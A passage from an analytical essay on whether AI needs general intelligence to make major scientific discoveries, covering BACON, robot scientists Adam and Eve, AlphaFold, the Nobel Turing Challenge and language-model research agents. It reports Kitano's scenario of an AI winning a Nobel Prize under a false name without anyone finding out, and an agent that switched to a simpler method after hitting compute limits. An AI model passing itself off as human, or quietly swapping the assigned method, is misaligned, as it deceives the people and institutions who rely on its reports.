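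Amodei argues that analysis is rarely what holds biology back. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and clean data on a single effect are scarce. If analysis takes a fifth of a project's time, making it instantaneous would make the project only 1.25 times as fast. Amodei looks for a much larger speedup from major discoveries, which are often new tools or techniques. He estimates that about one such discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make them at ten times the present rate or faster. He points out that the same few people often make several of them, and that many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

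This evidence is suggestive at best. The same few people may keep succeeding because early success brings money, staff and good collaborators. A larger problem for the necessity claim is that Amodei is writing about the pace of a whole field. A tool that did one part of the job very well might do little for the average project and still make a great discovery. Amodei cites AlphaFold as proof of principle, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain". Doing every task also doesn't require one generally intelligent machine, since a planner, a structure predictor and a laboratory robot might divide the tasks.

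His argument is best read as support for the prediction. If whole-job systems speed up discovery tenfold, companies have a strong incentive to build them, and one such system may well be first. Early use of AI has been closer to the role he wanted it to get beyond. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models taking on analysis, annotation and coordination at these institutes.

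### What language-model agents lack

Bisht and colleagues examine the kind of system Amodei's hopes rest on, a language model with tools and memory, and conclude that its training and design make it unfit for autonomous work in the natural sciences. They make an exception for mathematics because results there can be checked so quickly.

Their first complaint is that AI methods draw researchers towards questions with numerical targets and plentiful data, because the methods need both. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while AI adoption shrank the range of topics studied by 4.63%. That finding is about people using AI tools, so it doesn't directly show what an autonomous agent would choose to study.

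The second is missing knowledge. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and much of what experienced researchers know about unreliable reagents or suspicious-looking measurements is never published. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports a related problem in four attempts to have AI agents produce machine-learning papers with little human help. Three attempts failed. In one, the agent hit computing limits after only 1% of the training steps for a new method and switched to a simpler, familiar one. The fourth paper was accepted by a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Trehan and Chopra also quote two mathematicians who found that GPT-5 Pro relied too much on existing methods, and who blamed a literature that seldom explains why obvious strategies fail. Mathematics may therefore have the same problem, even though finished proofs are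 easy to check.

To test for the third, a lack of variety, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models from four companies 50 papers on materials and 52 on biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. They then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. On the materials papers, answers from different companies' models scored 0.64, nearly as close as repeated answers from the same model, at 0.72. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6. They suspect the cause is the stage of training in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer. The result is consistent with that, but training on much the same literature could have the same effect. The scores also compare models only with one another, and ten scientists asked to extend the same paper might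 overlap a good deal too.

Finally, Bisht and colleagues argue that the usual tests measure the wrong thing. Models have earned top marks on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays, and many scientific benchmarks reward a single correct prediction and ignore how a system handles a long investigation. They cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. The study also found that the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, compared with 1.5% for the tools and instructions around it. They conclude from this that better tools will not fix the problem. But the result also suggests that better models might, which fits poorly with their view that scale is not the answer.

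Most of this is a case for different training. Bisht and colleagues say that AI scientists are not impossible, and their remedies include records of failed experiments, simulators that check a model's reasoning during training, methods that preserve variety, and a public register of AI-generated hypotheses. None of these requires a system that can learn any task a person can. One of their examples favours specialised systems. In 2016, a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds than experienced chemists did. The paper therefore supports none of the three versions, and it weakens the prediction for anyone who expects today's general-purpose models to reach autonomous discovery just by getting larger.

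One remedy, proposed by Bisht and colleagues, is for an agent to keep an explicit record of its beliefs, perhaps as a network of hypotheses whose probabilities change with each result, and to add new hypotheses when an anomaly appears. Updating the probabilities is routine, but the proposal does not explain where the new hypotheses would come from, and on Deutsch's account, coming up with them takes creativity.

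## The case that discovery is search, which specialised systems can do

Herbert Simon, a co-author of the 1958 chess paper, argues in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987) that scientists think in the same ways as chess players choosing moves, doctors making diagnoses and architects designing houses. All of them search a problem space, the set of situations reachable through permitted steps, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb for picking out the more promising steps. Scientists search several such spaces, including those of hypotheses, experiments, instruments and representations. Simon did not think that new hypotheses require a special creative faculty. On this view, insight is only recognition, in which an expert sees a familiar cue and remembers what goes with it.

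This thesis does not by itself show that a specialised system can make discoveries. If people solve every problem with general intelligence, scientists use it too. Whether one can depends on how little the search requires. Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, distinguish strong methods, which experts tailor to a field they understand well, from weak ones, such as proposing candidates and testing each in turn, which need little knowledge and work on almost any subject. Scientists doing revolutionary work have to rely on weak methods because nobody yet knows enough to devise strong ones, so their work looks more like a novice's trial and error than an expert's calculation. If that is right, a program with a few weak methods and the facts of one field could make discoveries there and be useless at everything else.

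### BACON and Kepler's third law

In *Computerized Creativity*, a review of a 1987 book by Simon's group, Thagard reports the objection the group faced most often, that a computer may play chess but will never discover relativity. The group replied with programs that repeated famous discoveries. The best known is BACON, which Pat Langley began in the late 1970s and named after Francis Bacon, the philosopher who urged scientists to build theories from observations.

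One of its tests was Kepler's third law, published in 1619, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P. The program first checks whether D or P is constant, and neither is. When two quantities rise together, as D and P do, the program computes their ratio. D/P is not constant either, but it falls as D rises. When one quantity rises as another falls, the program multiplies them, so it multiplies D by D/P to get D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is constant.

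*Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019) uses modern values for the planets. The steps below use rounded modern figures, with distances in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun and periods in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

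The last column is constant to within about 0.1%. This is within the small error the program allows, so the program records D³/P² = constant as a law. The law implies that a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth would take eight years to complete an orbit.

BACON could also define properties that nobody had measured. Simon and his co-authors describe an experiment with five blocks, A to E. A stretched spring joins two blocks at a time, and the data record each block's acceleration on release. When A is the first block, the ratios of the two accelerations for B, C, D and E are 1.20, 0.80, 1.60 and 1.80. The program stores each ratio as a property of the second block. When B is the first block, the ratios for C, D and E are 0.667, 1.33 and 1.50, and dividing each by the number already stored for that block gives 0.833 every time. The program then arrives at a law in which each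 block has a fixed number, which physicists call its mass. Rules of the same kind led it to the gas law, Ohm's law and atomic weights as multiples of hydrogen's.

Simon and colleagues acknowledged that BACON did not design experiments, collect data or invent instruments, and that it had found nothing new to science. They anticipated the objection that the programmers had built the answer into the program, and replied that they knew of no formal test for this. They said one could only examine the program for assumptions made to fit the case, and they judged it reasonably free of them.

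### Who chose the variables

The assumptions that matter most may lie in the data. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argue that BACON is flawed as a model of discovery because it starts from representations that people prepared by hand. They note that Kepler had many kinds of data and could have read them in many ways, and conclude that BACON works only in a world of "hand-picked, pre-structured data" (quoted in Harkness, *Salient Sentence Summary*). Kepler had spent years on other ideas. In 1596, for example, he tried to explain the planets' spacing by fitting the five regular solids, which include the cube and the tetrahedron, inside one another.

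Simple arithmetic supports the criticism. Once somebody has decided that the law is a power of D divided by a power of P, with neither power larger than three, there are only nine formulas to try, and a program could test them all without heuristics. Most of the difficulty lay in narrowing the problem to D and P.

Later programs share this feature. Battleday and Gershman describe AI Feynman, which looks for formulas in tables of physical measurements. Given a table of the force between two bodies, their masses, their positions and the gravitational constant, it recovers Newton's law of gravitation. Newton had to suppose that such a constant existed and that nothing else affected the force.

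People helped BACON with more than the choice of variables. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, notes that the program's first version found Kepler's law from data on three invented planets that fitted the law exactly. Heeffer also examines the sine law of refraction, which describes how light bends as it passes from one material into another. BACON's programmers gave it calculated sines for light entering water or oil from a vacuum. Scholars before the seventeenth century had no vacuum to experiment with and relied on the tables in Ptolemy's *Optics*. For light passing from air into water, those tables perfectly fit a different formula. If n is the angle of incidence in tens of degrees, the angle of refraction is (33n − n²)/4, so 10° gives 8°, 20° gives 15.5° and 80° gives 50°. Heeffer attributes the pattern to a Babylonian habit of building tables in which the steps shrink by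 a constant amount. A program searching those figures could easily have found this formula instead of the sine law.

Heeffer still accepts that discovery is a kind of problem solving, so Simon could keep his thesis while giving up BACON as an account of history. Simon also had better replies than the one about hidden assumptions. His *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* reports that four of fourteen college students found Kepler's law when researchers gave them the numbers without saying what they stood for. This is good evidence that ordinary thinking can find the formula, but it doesn't explain where the columns of data come from, because the students, like BACON, started with them.

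Simon's answer to that question was more search. He counted representations among the spaces that scientists explore, and acknowledged that great discoveries often have to wait for a new representation, such as differential equations. Chalmers and colleagues argue that a separate module could not supply BACON's representations, because perceiving a situation and reasoning about it are inseparable even in principle. Neural networks have weakened this objection. AlexNet learned its own intermediate features from raw pictures, so a machine can build part of its representation without the full range of human thought. But people still chose the network's inputs and decided which answers were right.

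In 1988, in the journal *New Ideas in Psychology*, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi objected that programs such as BACON solve problems that somebody has already set, whereas creative people find problems and care enough to pursue them. Simon replied in the same issue, and Csikszentmihalyi answered with a rejoinder titled "Solving a problem is not finding a new one". His argument drew partly on his work with Jacob Getzels, in which art students chose objects for a still life and drew them. Students who spent longer exploring the objects before settling on a composition tended to produce drawings that judges thought more original.

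Simon had already described how a surprise gave him his own life's problem. As a student in 1935, he looked at how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying the staff who led activities there. Economics had taught him that officials should divide the money so that the last dollar spent on each did equal good, but nobody was doing this, and he couldn't see how anyone could. He began to ask how people decide when they cannot work out the best choice, and the question occupied him for the next 52 years. KEKADA, a program he built with Deepak Kulkarni, also takes research problems from surprises. When an experimental result falls outside the range the program predicted, it investigates that anomaly next. In simulation, it followed the path by which the biochemist Hans Krebs worked out how the body makes urea.

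This shows that a mechanical rule can generate one problem from another. The rule needs expectations, however, and Kulkarni and Simon had to supply KEKADA's. Simon also admits a gap that is closer to what Deutsch had in mind. He had noticed that about half the different words in a book occur once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times, and found the formula 1/(i(i + 1)), where i is the number of occurrences. He thought this step was much like what BACON does. To explain the formula, he then pictured words moving through a cascade of pools, each staying level because as much flows in from the pool above as runs out to the one below, but he could not explain where the idea of the cascade came from.

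### The robot scientists

BACON searched tables that people had filled in. Other programs dealt with laboratory data, and eventually ran the laboratory.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg conceived the first such system, DENDRAL. A chemist gives the program a compound's formula and its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments into which the molecule breaks. The program lists possible structures, discards those that conflict with known chemistry, predicts how each of the rest would fragment and ranks them by how well the predictions match the spectrum. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, worked out fragmentation rules from examples, and in 1976 its creators published rules it had found for a family of steroids that chemists' existing rules did not cover. The rules were a modest discovery, made by a program that could only analyse mass spectra.

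Adam, whose main results King and his colleagues reported in 2009, also ran experiments. Biologists knew most of the chemical reactions that keep baker's yeast alive, but for some of them they didn't know which gene makes the enzyme responsible. Adam found candidate genes by looking up genes that make the same enzyme in other organisms and searching the yeast genome for similar sequences. It then grew yeast strains that lacked a candidate gene, with and without particular nutrients, and compared their growth with that of normal yeast. If removing the gene had the predicted effect, this supported the hypothesis that the gene makes the enzyme.

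Adam proposed 20 hypotheses about 13 such enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. The team checked one case by hand and confirmed that three genes Adam had picked out make an enzyme the cell uses to produce lysine, an amino acid. The team also found that published work missing from Adam's database already supported six of the 20.

The robot chose the genes, strains and nutrients, and drew conclusions from the growth curves. People gave it a logical model of yeast metabolism, the gene databases, the collection of mutant strains and the one type of question it could investigate. A technician refilled its supplies. In a 2004 trial, the underlying method for choosing experiments reached a given accuracy at about a third of the cost of always picking the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth of the cost of picking at random.

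Eve, which its builders described in 2015, looked for drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases. The team engineered some yeast strains to depend on a parasite's version of an essential enzyme, and others to depend on the human version. A promising compound slows the growth of the first kind but not the second. People chose the chemical library, the targets and the definition of success. Eve screened part of the library, retested the hits, fitted a statistical model relating a compound's structure to its effect and used the model to choose what to test next. Its best-known finding is that TNP-470, a compound researchers had developed against cancer, blocks an enzyme that one of the malaria parasites needs. This was a laboratory result, which is far from showing that the compound can cure patients.

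Neither robot's findings were of Nobel rank, but search has led people to discoveries that were. Kitano (2021), who proposes testing hypotheses exhaustively, applies Simon's thesis to two of them in *Nobel Turing Challenge*. Shinya Yamanaka wanted to turn adult cells back into stem cells. He and Kazutoshi Takahashi began with 24 candidate genes, found that all of them together worked in mouse cells, and removed genes until only four were left. A robot could follow that procedure. Kitano's other case is harder to fit. A visitor to Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too much of a chemical and got a thin film instead of the expected powder, which led to plastics that conduct electricity. Kitano treats the mistake as a random step beyond the usual search range. But a machine that kept to sensible concentrations would never have taken that step, and one that did would need some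 reason to investigate a spoiled batch.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best evidence that a specialised system can do work of the highest importance. It predicts the position of every atom in a folded protein from the order of the protein's amino acids. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested such predictions every two years. Laboratories provide the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have worked out but not published, and competing teams predict the shapes.

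The first AlphaFold won CASP in 2018 but was still far from reliable. DeepMind rebuilt it almost from scratch, and the new version won in 2020 with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The score reflects the share of amino acids that a prediction places close to their true positions, and CASP's organisers considered scores above about 90 comparable to laboratory results. The typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 for the next-best method. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

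AlphaFold works differently from BACON. It compares the target protein with related sequences from other species. If two positions tend to mutate together, they are probably in contact in the folded protein, because a change in one would otherwise spoil the fit. The network combines these clues with what it has learned from known structures and refines its estimate over several passes, rather than trying out shapes one by one. Most of the searching took place in training, as the computer adjusted tens of millions of weights to reduce the gap between predicted and measured structures.

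That training depended on about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, which came from half a century of laboratory work, much of it slow and costly. People also chose the problem and the measure of success and supplied the learning method, and the biologists who use the predictions interpret them.

Adam was autonomous but lacked AlphaFold's importance, while AlphaFold lacks autonomy. The necessity claim implies that no specialised system will ever have both. Nothing about either system explains why that should be impossible, but no one has yet combined autonomy and importance at Nobel level.

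### Why science might resemble chess

King gives general reasons to expect that someone will. He thinks science suits AI because it is abstract, like chess and Go, and because scientific problems are restricted in scope. AI systems used to struggle with what he calls the "Cabbages and Kings" problem, which is working out which facts, out of everything there is to know, are relevant. Bar-Hillel's translator faced this problem in every sentence, whereas a system investigating yeast enzymes needs facts about yeast and enzymes but not about politics. King also observes that, although experiments may be noisy and hard to interpret, nature does not try to mislead the experimenter as opponents do in business or war. In this respect science may even be easier than chess, where the other player sets traps.

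The point about scope fits Adam well, since everything it needed could go into a database. It fits less well at the start of an inquiry, when a scientist may have to widen the scope, as Lavoisier did by bringing air into chemistry. Someone first has to restrict a problem's scope correctly, and so far people have done most of that work. King concedes much of this, saying that present systems usually work in domains that people choose, with instruments and hypothesis languages largely fixed in advance, and that people are still better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones.

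People's records of nature can be dishonest even though nature isn't, as Ptolemy's tables show. A robot that takes its own measurements avoids some of this problem, but it can still draw a wrong conclusion from a contaminated sample or a faulty sensor. King himself says that future systems must learn to distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment. His argument is persuasive for well-understood fields where tests are cheap, and it makes a specialised discoverer quite plausible there. It is weaker where the existing understanding of a field is wrong.

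### Tools in place of general AI

If specialised systems can do so much, some people would rather not build more general ones. Holden Karnofsky, then running the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2012 that developers build "tool AI" that works like Google Maps, which plans a route and leaves the driving to a person. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, makes a more detailed proposal in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he wants governments to prevent that combination, partly by limiting the computing power that developers may use to train and run a model. Tools with one or two of these traits would remain legal, including AlphaFold and a descendant of Adam that ran a laboratory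 alone but could study only yeast.

Aguirre wants safety requirements that grow stricter as a system gains more of the three properties, and he doesn't claim that tools are harmless. He would allow general AI if its developers could show that people would keep control of it. His approach gives up the broad, independent AI scientist that Amodei hopes for. That would slow discovery somewhat if Amodei is right that the largest gains come from automating the whole job. Discoveries that depend on an unexpected connection between fields would still be possible, but a person would have to make the connection or ask a broad model the right question.

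A common objection is that owners will turn AI tools into autonomous agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems which choose their own data and actions will outperform those that wait for instructions, so their owners will have a reason to let them choose. Adam's savings on experiments illustrate this advantage, but they also show that a system can have it while working in a single field, which Aguirre's rule allows. The incentive is harder to contain with general-purpose models, because they already work across many fields. A laboratory that lets a capable one run its own experiments has added autonomy, the missing property, even if it only wanted a faster assistant.

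## The Nobel Turing Challenge

Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who runs Sony's AI research company, has the most ambitious plan for putting Simon's idea of discovery as search into practice. In *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (2016), he challenged researchers to build an AI system that could make biomedical discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. He described the project more fully in 2021 and named it the Nobel Turing Challenge. Its aim is to develop "AI Scientists" that can do research autonomously, make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050.

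Kitano thinks biology has become too large for human researchers to keep up with. Researchers publish more than a million papers a year, far more than anyone can read, and the papers leave things out. He cites a sentence stating that a protein exports a complex of two others from the cell nucleus, without specifying where the complex goes or whether every form of it leaves. Readers fill such gaps from their own knowledge and may fill them differently. Some papers also contradict the majority, and few people have time to find out whether these are mistakes or the first signs of a discovery. Kitano compares present-day science to a cottage industry and wants to industrialize it.

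### The goals and the sign of success

The 2021 statement sets two goals. The first is a machine that does research with a high degree of autonomy and makes discoveries at scale. The second is a machine that chooses its topics strategically and can explain, in publications and elsewhere, its methods and reasoning, the value of its findings, and their likely uses and social effects. Kitano says a machine that met both goals would be almost comparable to a top human scientist.

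Kitano would count the Challenge as practically met when the Nobel committee has to watch for confusion about who, or what, a possible winner is. He points out that nobody knows who Satoshi Nakamoto is, although the bitcoin paper published under that name had an enormous effect. A developer could likewise give an AI scientist a false name and a publication record. In his part of *Proposals from Visionary Council* (Kitano, Kobayashi and colleagues), a set of suggestions for a Japanese government research programme, he describes trying to win the prize without anyone finding out that the discoverer is an AI, which he calls the highest level of Turing test. The abstract of an Oxford talk, OxTalks' *The Nobel Turing Challenge*, also mentions that the committee might honour an AI without noticing.

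This sign has little to do with the quality of the science. If a machine found a cure for Alzheimer's disease and published it openly as a machine, nobody would mistake it for a human. It also could not win, since only living people and organisations are eligible for Nobel Prizes. Kitano calls the prize a symbol of the level he is aiming at, and says one discovery would not be enough because the machine should produce them continuously.

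There is also some tension between making a system pass for a human scientist and making one worth building. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020) warns against taking the Turing Test comparison too far, because automated methods often lead to different kinds of discovery than manual methods do. It borrows Turing's example of a man racing an aeroplane: nobody would slow the aeroplane to the runner's speed. Kitano also hopes for what he calls an alternative form of science, and leaves open whether a successful AI scientist would resemble a human one.

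### Searching without judging value first

Scientists normally work on whatever they think is most likely to lead to something important, which Kitano calls the value-driven approach. His AI scientist would take an exploration-driven approach, maximising the chance of making a discovery, whatever its importance. It would generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, because some would probably be major discoveries or the basis for them. He compares this to the change in genetics when researchers stopped choosing which genes to measure by intuition and began measuring all of them at once.

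The machine would draw its hypotheses from papers, databases and its own experiments, check them against its existing knowledge, and have robots test those that needed it. Because much of the published record is wrong, incomplete or even fabricated, the machine would respond to conflicting results by splitting its knowledge into two internally consistent versions and working with both. A later experiment might eliminate one version, or show that the results held under different conditions, which would let the machine merge the two versions again.

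Many hypotheses depend on others, and Kitano arranges them in a tree. Suppose a biological process, h1, could be explained either by h2 alone or by h3 and h4 together. Here h2 depends on the molecular mechanisms h5 and h6, h3 on h6 and h7, and h4 on h8. If experiments support h6 but rule out h5, the explanation through h2 fails, and the machine tests h7 and h8 next. The result for h6 is still useful because h3 also depends on it. In an exhaustive search, each point on the tree would be a set of hypotheses, and the machine would work out which data it needed to test them.

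His main reason for ignoring value at the start is what he calls the horizon problem. A great discovery sometimes depends on a series of results that seem unimportant, and people who choose projects by their expected value will stop before they reach it. A machine that tested the unpromising steps anyway would reach the discovery.

Yamanaka's reprogramming of adult cells is a small example of such a barrier. None of the 24 candidate genes worked alone, so a search that kept only genes that showed promise individually would have found nothing. But the case does not support searching without regard to value. Kitano says that the project had a well-defined goal with obvious medical importance, and he admires how it combined a search of biological databases with experiments to narrow down the results. He argues that exploration would cover such projects too, because an unbiased search would eventually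 include their hypotheses. But a mouse has roughly 20,000 genes, and there are about 6.7 quadrillion ways to choose four of them. A laboratory that tested a million combinations a day would need 18 million years. Choosing four from 24 leaves only 10,626 combinations, so most of the reduction came from knowing which 24 genes to start with.

To make the search manageable, Kitano would begin with hypotheses about the molecular mechanisms behind biological processes. He reasons that every biological phenomenon results from interactions between molecules, and that even a signal from outside the body has no effect until a receptor turns it into a molecular interaction. Molecular facts would therefore be the basis for explaining more complex things, such as diseases. Later the machine would move up to cells, organs and whole organisms, and to general principles such as feedback. This is a sensible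 way to start, but it relies on a person's judgement about where to look.

### Brute force and the right question

Kitano expects two objections. Testing everything may be hopelessly inefficient, and many scientists think the important skill is asking the right question. He answers both with the history of chess. He quotes a 1963 collection, *Computers and Thought*, whose editors wrote that brute-force computing through all but the most trivial problems "just won't do". In his account, chess programs later succeeded through massive computation, large stores of past games and machine learning.

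Kitano also cites Go as evidence that a search free of human habits can explore possibilities that people never consider. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players, learned first from records of human games, so its exploration began close to the way people play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves, learned only by playing itself, and beat AlphaGo.

Kitano argues that asking the right question matters so much because careers are short and budgets limited, so a scientist can investigate only a few things. If machines made testing fast and cheap enough, a researcher could take detours. In an article published in Japanese in 2016, which appears in English with the Visionary Council proposals, he concludes that "asking all the questions" guarantees that the right one is among them.

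The chess record supports a weaker conclusion than Kitano draws from it. It shows that experts were wrong about how much machines could achieve by calculation, and that hand-written imitations of human thinking were a poor approach. But every successful program took value into account when it searched. Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero both used estimates of value to skip most of the possibilities. A machine searching for discoveries would have to test hypotheses by experiment, and Kitano concedes that this takes far more resources than checking a chess position and that the space to search may be infinite.

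One of his own examples supports this. He cites a robot that searched 200 million combinations of settings for growing retinal cells from stem cells. Genki Kanda and colleagues reported in 2022 that the robot had actually tried 143 combinations in 111 days. It judged each by the pigment in the cells and used a statistical model to decide what to try next. This impressive reduction in trials came from having a measure of success to guide the search.

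The guarantee about questions has a similar weakness, because a machine can generate only questions it can state. Kitano comes close to admitting this in the Japanese article. He says that generating hypotheses is the most important and least developed part of the plan, and that doing it purely at random would be impractical. He adds that any restriction has to be chosen with extreme care, because it amounts to deciding what cannot happen in the world. Lavoisier's contemporaries had made such a decision about air. Designing the generator would then require the same judgement that scientists use to pick a question.

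So the horizon argument is best taken as a reason to spend part of a large research budget on unpromising questions. Kitano's later position is compatible with this. He calls working out how to sample the space one of the most important research problems, and he describes two roles for AI scientists, a "Problem Solver" that works on what its owners value and an "Explorer" that does not.

### Whether it needs general intelligence

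The proposal does not state that a machine must have general intelligence to make a great discovery. In the Japanese article, Kitano separates his project from attempts to build human-like AI and describes the system he wants as "super-human in a specific and limited area". The 2021 statement describes a collection of interacting software and hardware modules, possibly including human experts. The goal is autonomous discovery at scale, with discovery treated as search, and a specialised system could in principle achieve it.

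The goal of choosing topics and explaining results calls for something much closer to a human scientist, because explaining how a finding might affect society takes some understanding of people. But as with taste in problems, a machine might have this ability in only one field. A person could also write the paper, since that is separate from making the discovery.

In his advice to the Japanese government, Kitano argues against relying on one all-knowing machine. He suggests that people's interests come from their particular experiences. If the same is true of AI scientists, a single system with access to everything might never make a major discovery, whereas a group of systems with different histories would ask different questions. This is speculative, since he has no experiment to support it, but it lets him accept that great discoveries need a wide range of interests without requiring one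 system to have them all. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, a reprint of an October 2025 Nature feature, reports that people at the Challenge's meetings still discuss whether an AI scientist would need artificial general intelligence.

*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey, proposes another version of the test, the "Nobel-Turing Test", in which the agent itself must identify a foundational gap in knowledge, form a non-obvious hypothesis, and design a new experimental method. This comes close to Level 5 on King's scale, though the survey also allows a team of people and agents to take the test. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's notice for a 2020 webinar, *AI Development for Scientific Discovery*, similarly allows AI scientists to work with others. If people may take part, a success would be little evidence that a machine can make such discoveries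 alone.

### Where it stands in 2026

The Challenge now has a small community around it. A workshop near Stockholm in October 2023 led to King, Kitano and colleagues' *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science*, which commits its signatories to using AI for the benefit of science and humanity. King, one of the organisers, wrote in August 2026 that "Progress is ahead of schedule". He is optimistic because language models, research agents and laboratory robots make it possible to build systems far more general than his own Adam and Eve, and he thinks the remaining problem is to integrate them. A year earlier he had told Nature's reporter that AI would almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, and that the question was whether it would take 10 years or 50, which would be 25 years past the Challenge's deadline.

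King has also replaced Kitano's sign with stricter rules. A qualifying system must make an important new discovery, supply the decisive idea itself, and have a complete record of what people did. Other researchers must be able to replicate or verify the result, and the system must explain the result and its limits. It should also succeed on more than one problem. It doesn't have to win a prize. King accepts formal proof as evidence, so a result in mathematics could qualify, even though there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

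One of his criteria complicates the use of the Challenge as evidence. For "generality", he asks for good performance across new domains, instruments and tasks as strong evidence. A specialised system that made several great discoveries in a single field might therefore score badly, even though it would refute the necessity claim. And if a general system passed, its generality would partly reflect the Challenge's own criteria.

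No system has yet met these rules in the experimental sciences. King still writes of success as in the future, and says that all existing AI scientists choose their experiments from a small set of types that people defined. Kitano is also stricter than King about the older robots, calling Adam and Eve highly automated but not autonomous because people designed both the problem and the process in detail.

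The sceptics in Nature's feature have different reasons for doubt. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI reported a study of 57 AI agents that could complete individual research tasks about 70% of the time. When they had to come up with an idea, plan and run the experiment, analyse the data and write a full report, the figure fell to 1%. An accumulation of ordinary errors could produce the same drop, even if the agents lacked no particular ability. If a project had 13 independent steps and an agent succeeded at each 70% of the time, it would finish about 1% of its projects. At 97% a step, it would finish about two-thirds. Real steps are not independent, and some may be much harder than others, so this calculation shows only that the drop is not by itself evidence that research requires general intelligence. The results also apply only to agents from 2025.

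Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, raises an objection that would remain even if AI systems became more reliable. He says they learn about the world only through data that people give them, and will struggle to generate new questions without experience of their own. The feature cites a model that could predict a planet's orbit but had not learned the laws behind it. Robots that run their own experiments would give AI systems some experience of the laboratory. It is less clear whether they would provide the experience of human life that Kambhampati also has in mind, or whether finding a better battery material requires it.

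Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California, who helped Kitano start the Challenge, thinks the field is neglecting research on systems that can examine their own reasoning, decide which kinds of experiment will be most useful and revise their theories when results come in. She expects Nobel-worthy discoveries to remain distant if language models keep getting most of the attention. Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, a San Francisco laboratory that builds AI scientists, told the same reporter that such a discovery could come "by 2030 at the latest".

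## Language-model research agents compared with specialised systems

Rodriques and Gil disagree about language models. Rodriques's laboratory is built on a third view, between the two described so far, that a general-purpose model has learned enough from its broad training to do research in many fields, although it is far better at some tasks than at others. It would not need to be designed for one kind of problem or to have the full range of human abilities. Bisht and colleagues criticise research agents of this kind.

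### Broad but uneven

In *Quo Vadis?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, comes close to stating this view. He argues that the best AI systems can already do highly autonomous research, especially when several agents share the work, and that the scientist's role can shrink largely to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. He also says that these systems make false statements, reason in ways nobody can inspect, and still need oversight.

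Such uneven ability is usually called "jagged". According to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, the best models now score a little over 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that covers all domains, yet still make laughable errors elsewhere. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the magazine that his company has bet that the best way to get a good model for any task is to build one model for all of them. He cites the "bitter lesson" of the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who observed that AI systems for chess, speech recognition and other tasks improved once researchers stopped dictating how to approach the problem.

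Chess is an awkward example for Chen, since AlphaZero needed a separately trained copy for each game. Sutton's observation supports general learning methods over hand-written knowledge, but it is compatible with building only specialised systems. The Economist's other evidence is more relevant. Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and his colleagues trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on questions about protein folding, and it also got better at spatial, scientific and general reasoning. This work is preliminary, and it shows that specialised training can improve general ability, whereas Chen's argument also requires that general training can improve specialised ability.

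Specialised systems also remain much cheaper. Héloïse Stevance, a physicist at Oxford, trained a supernova detector on her laptop with 15,000 examples, while only a few very rich companies can afford to build a leading language model.

The obvious reply to the third view is that such breadth already is general intelligence. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were generally intelligent despite their flaws, because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Jedlička himself writes that these models "increasingly exhibit capabilities of generalized intelligence". If these models are generally intelligent, a discovery by a research agent would not be evidence against the claim that autonomous discovery requires general intelligence.

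The reply leaves out the other part of general intelligence, the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks. Jedlička reports that recent systems have improved greatly on the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must find a rule it has never seen, but that people still do better on some of them. An agent that made a great discovery while failing at tasks like these would support the third view. The reply also creates a problem for anyone who uses the necessity claim to argue that society must build general AI to get the discoveries, because it implies that general AI is already here.

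### Research done entirely on a computer

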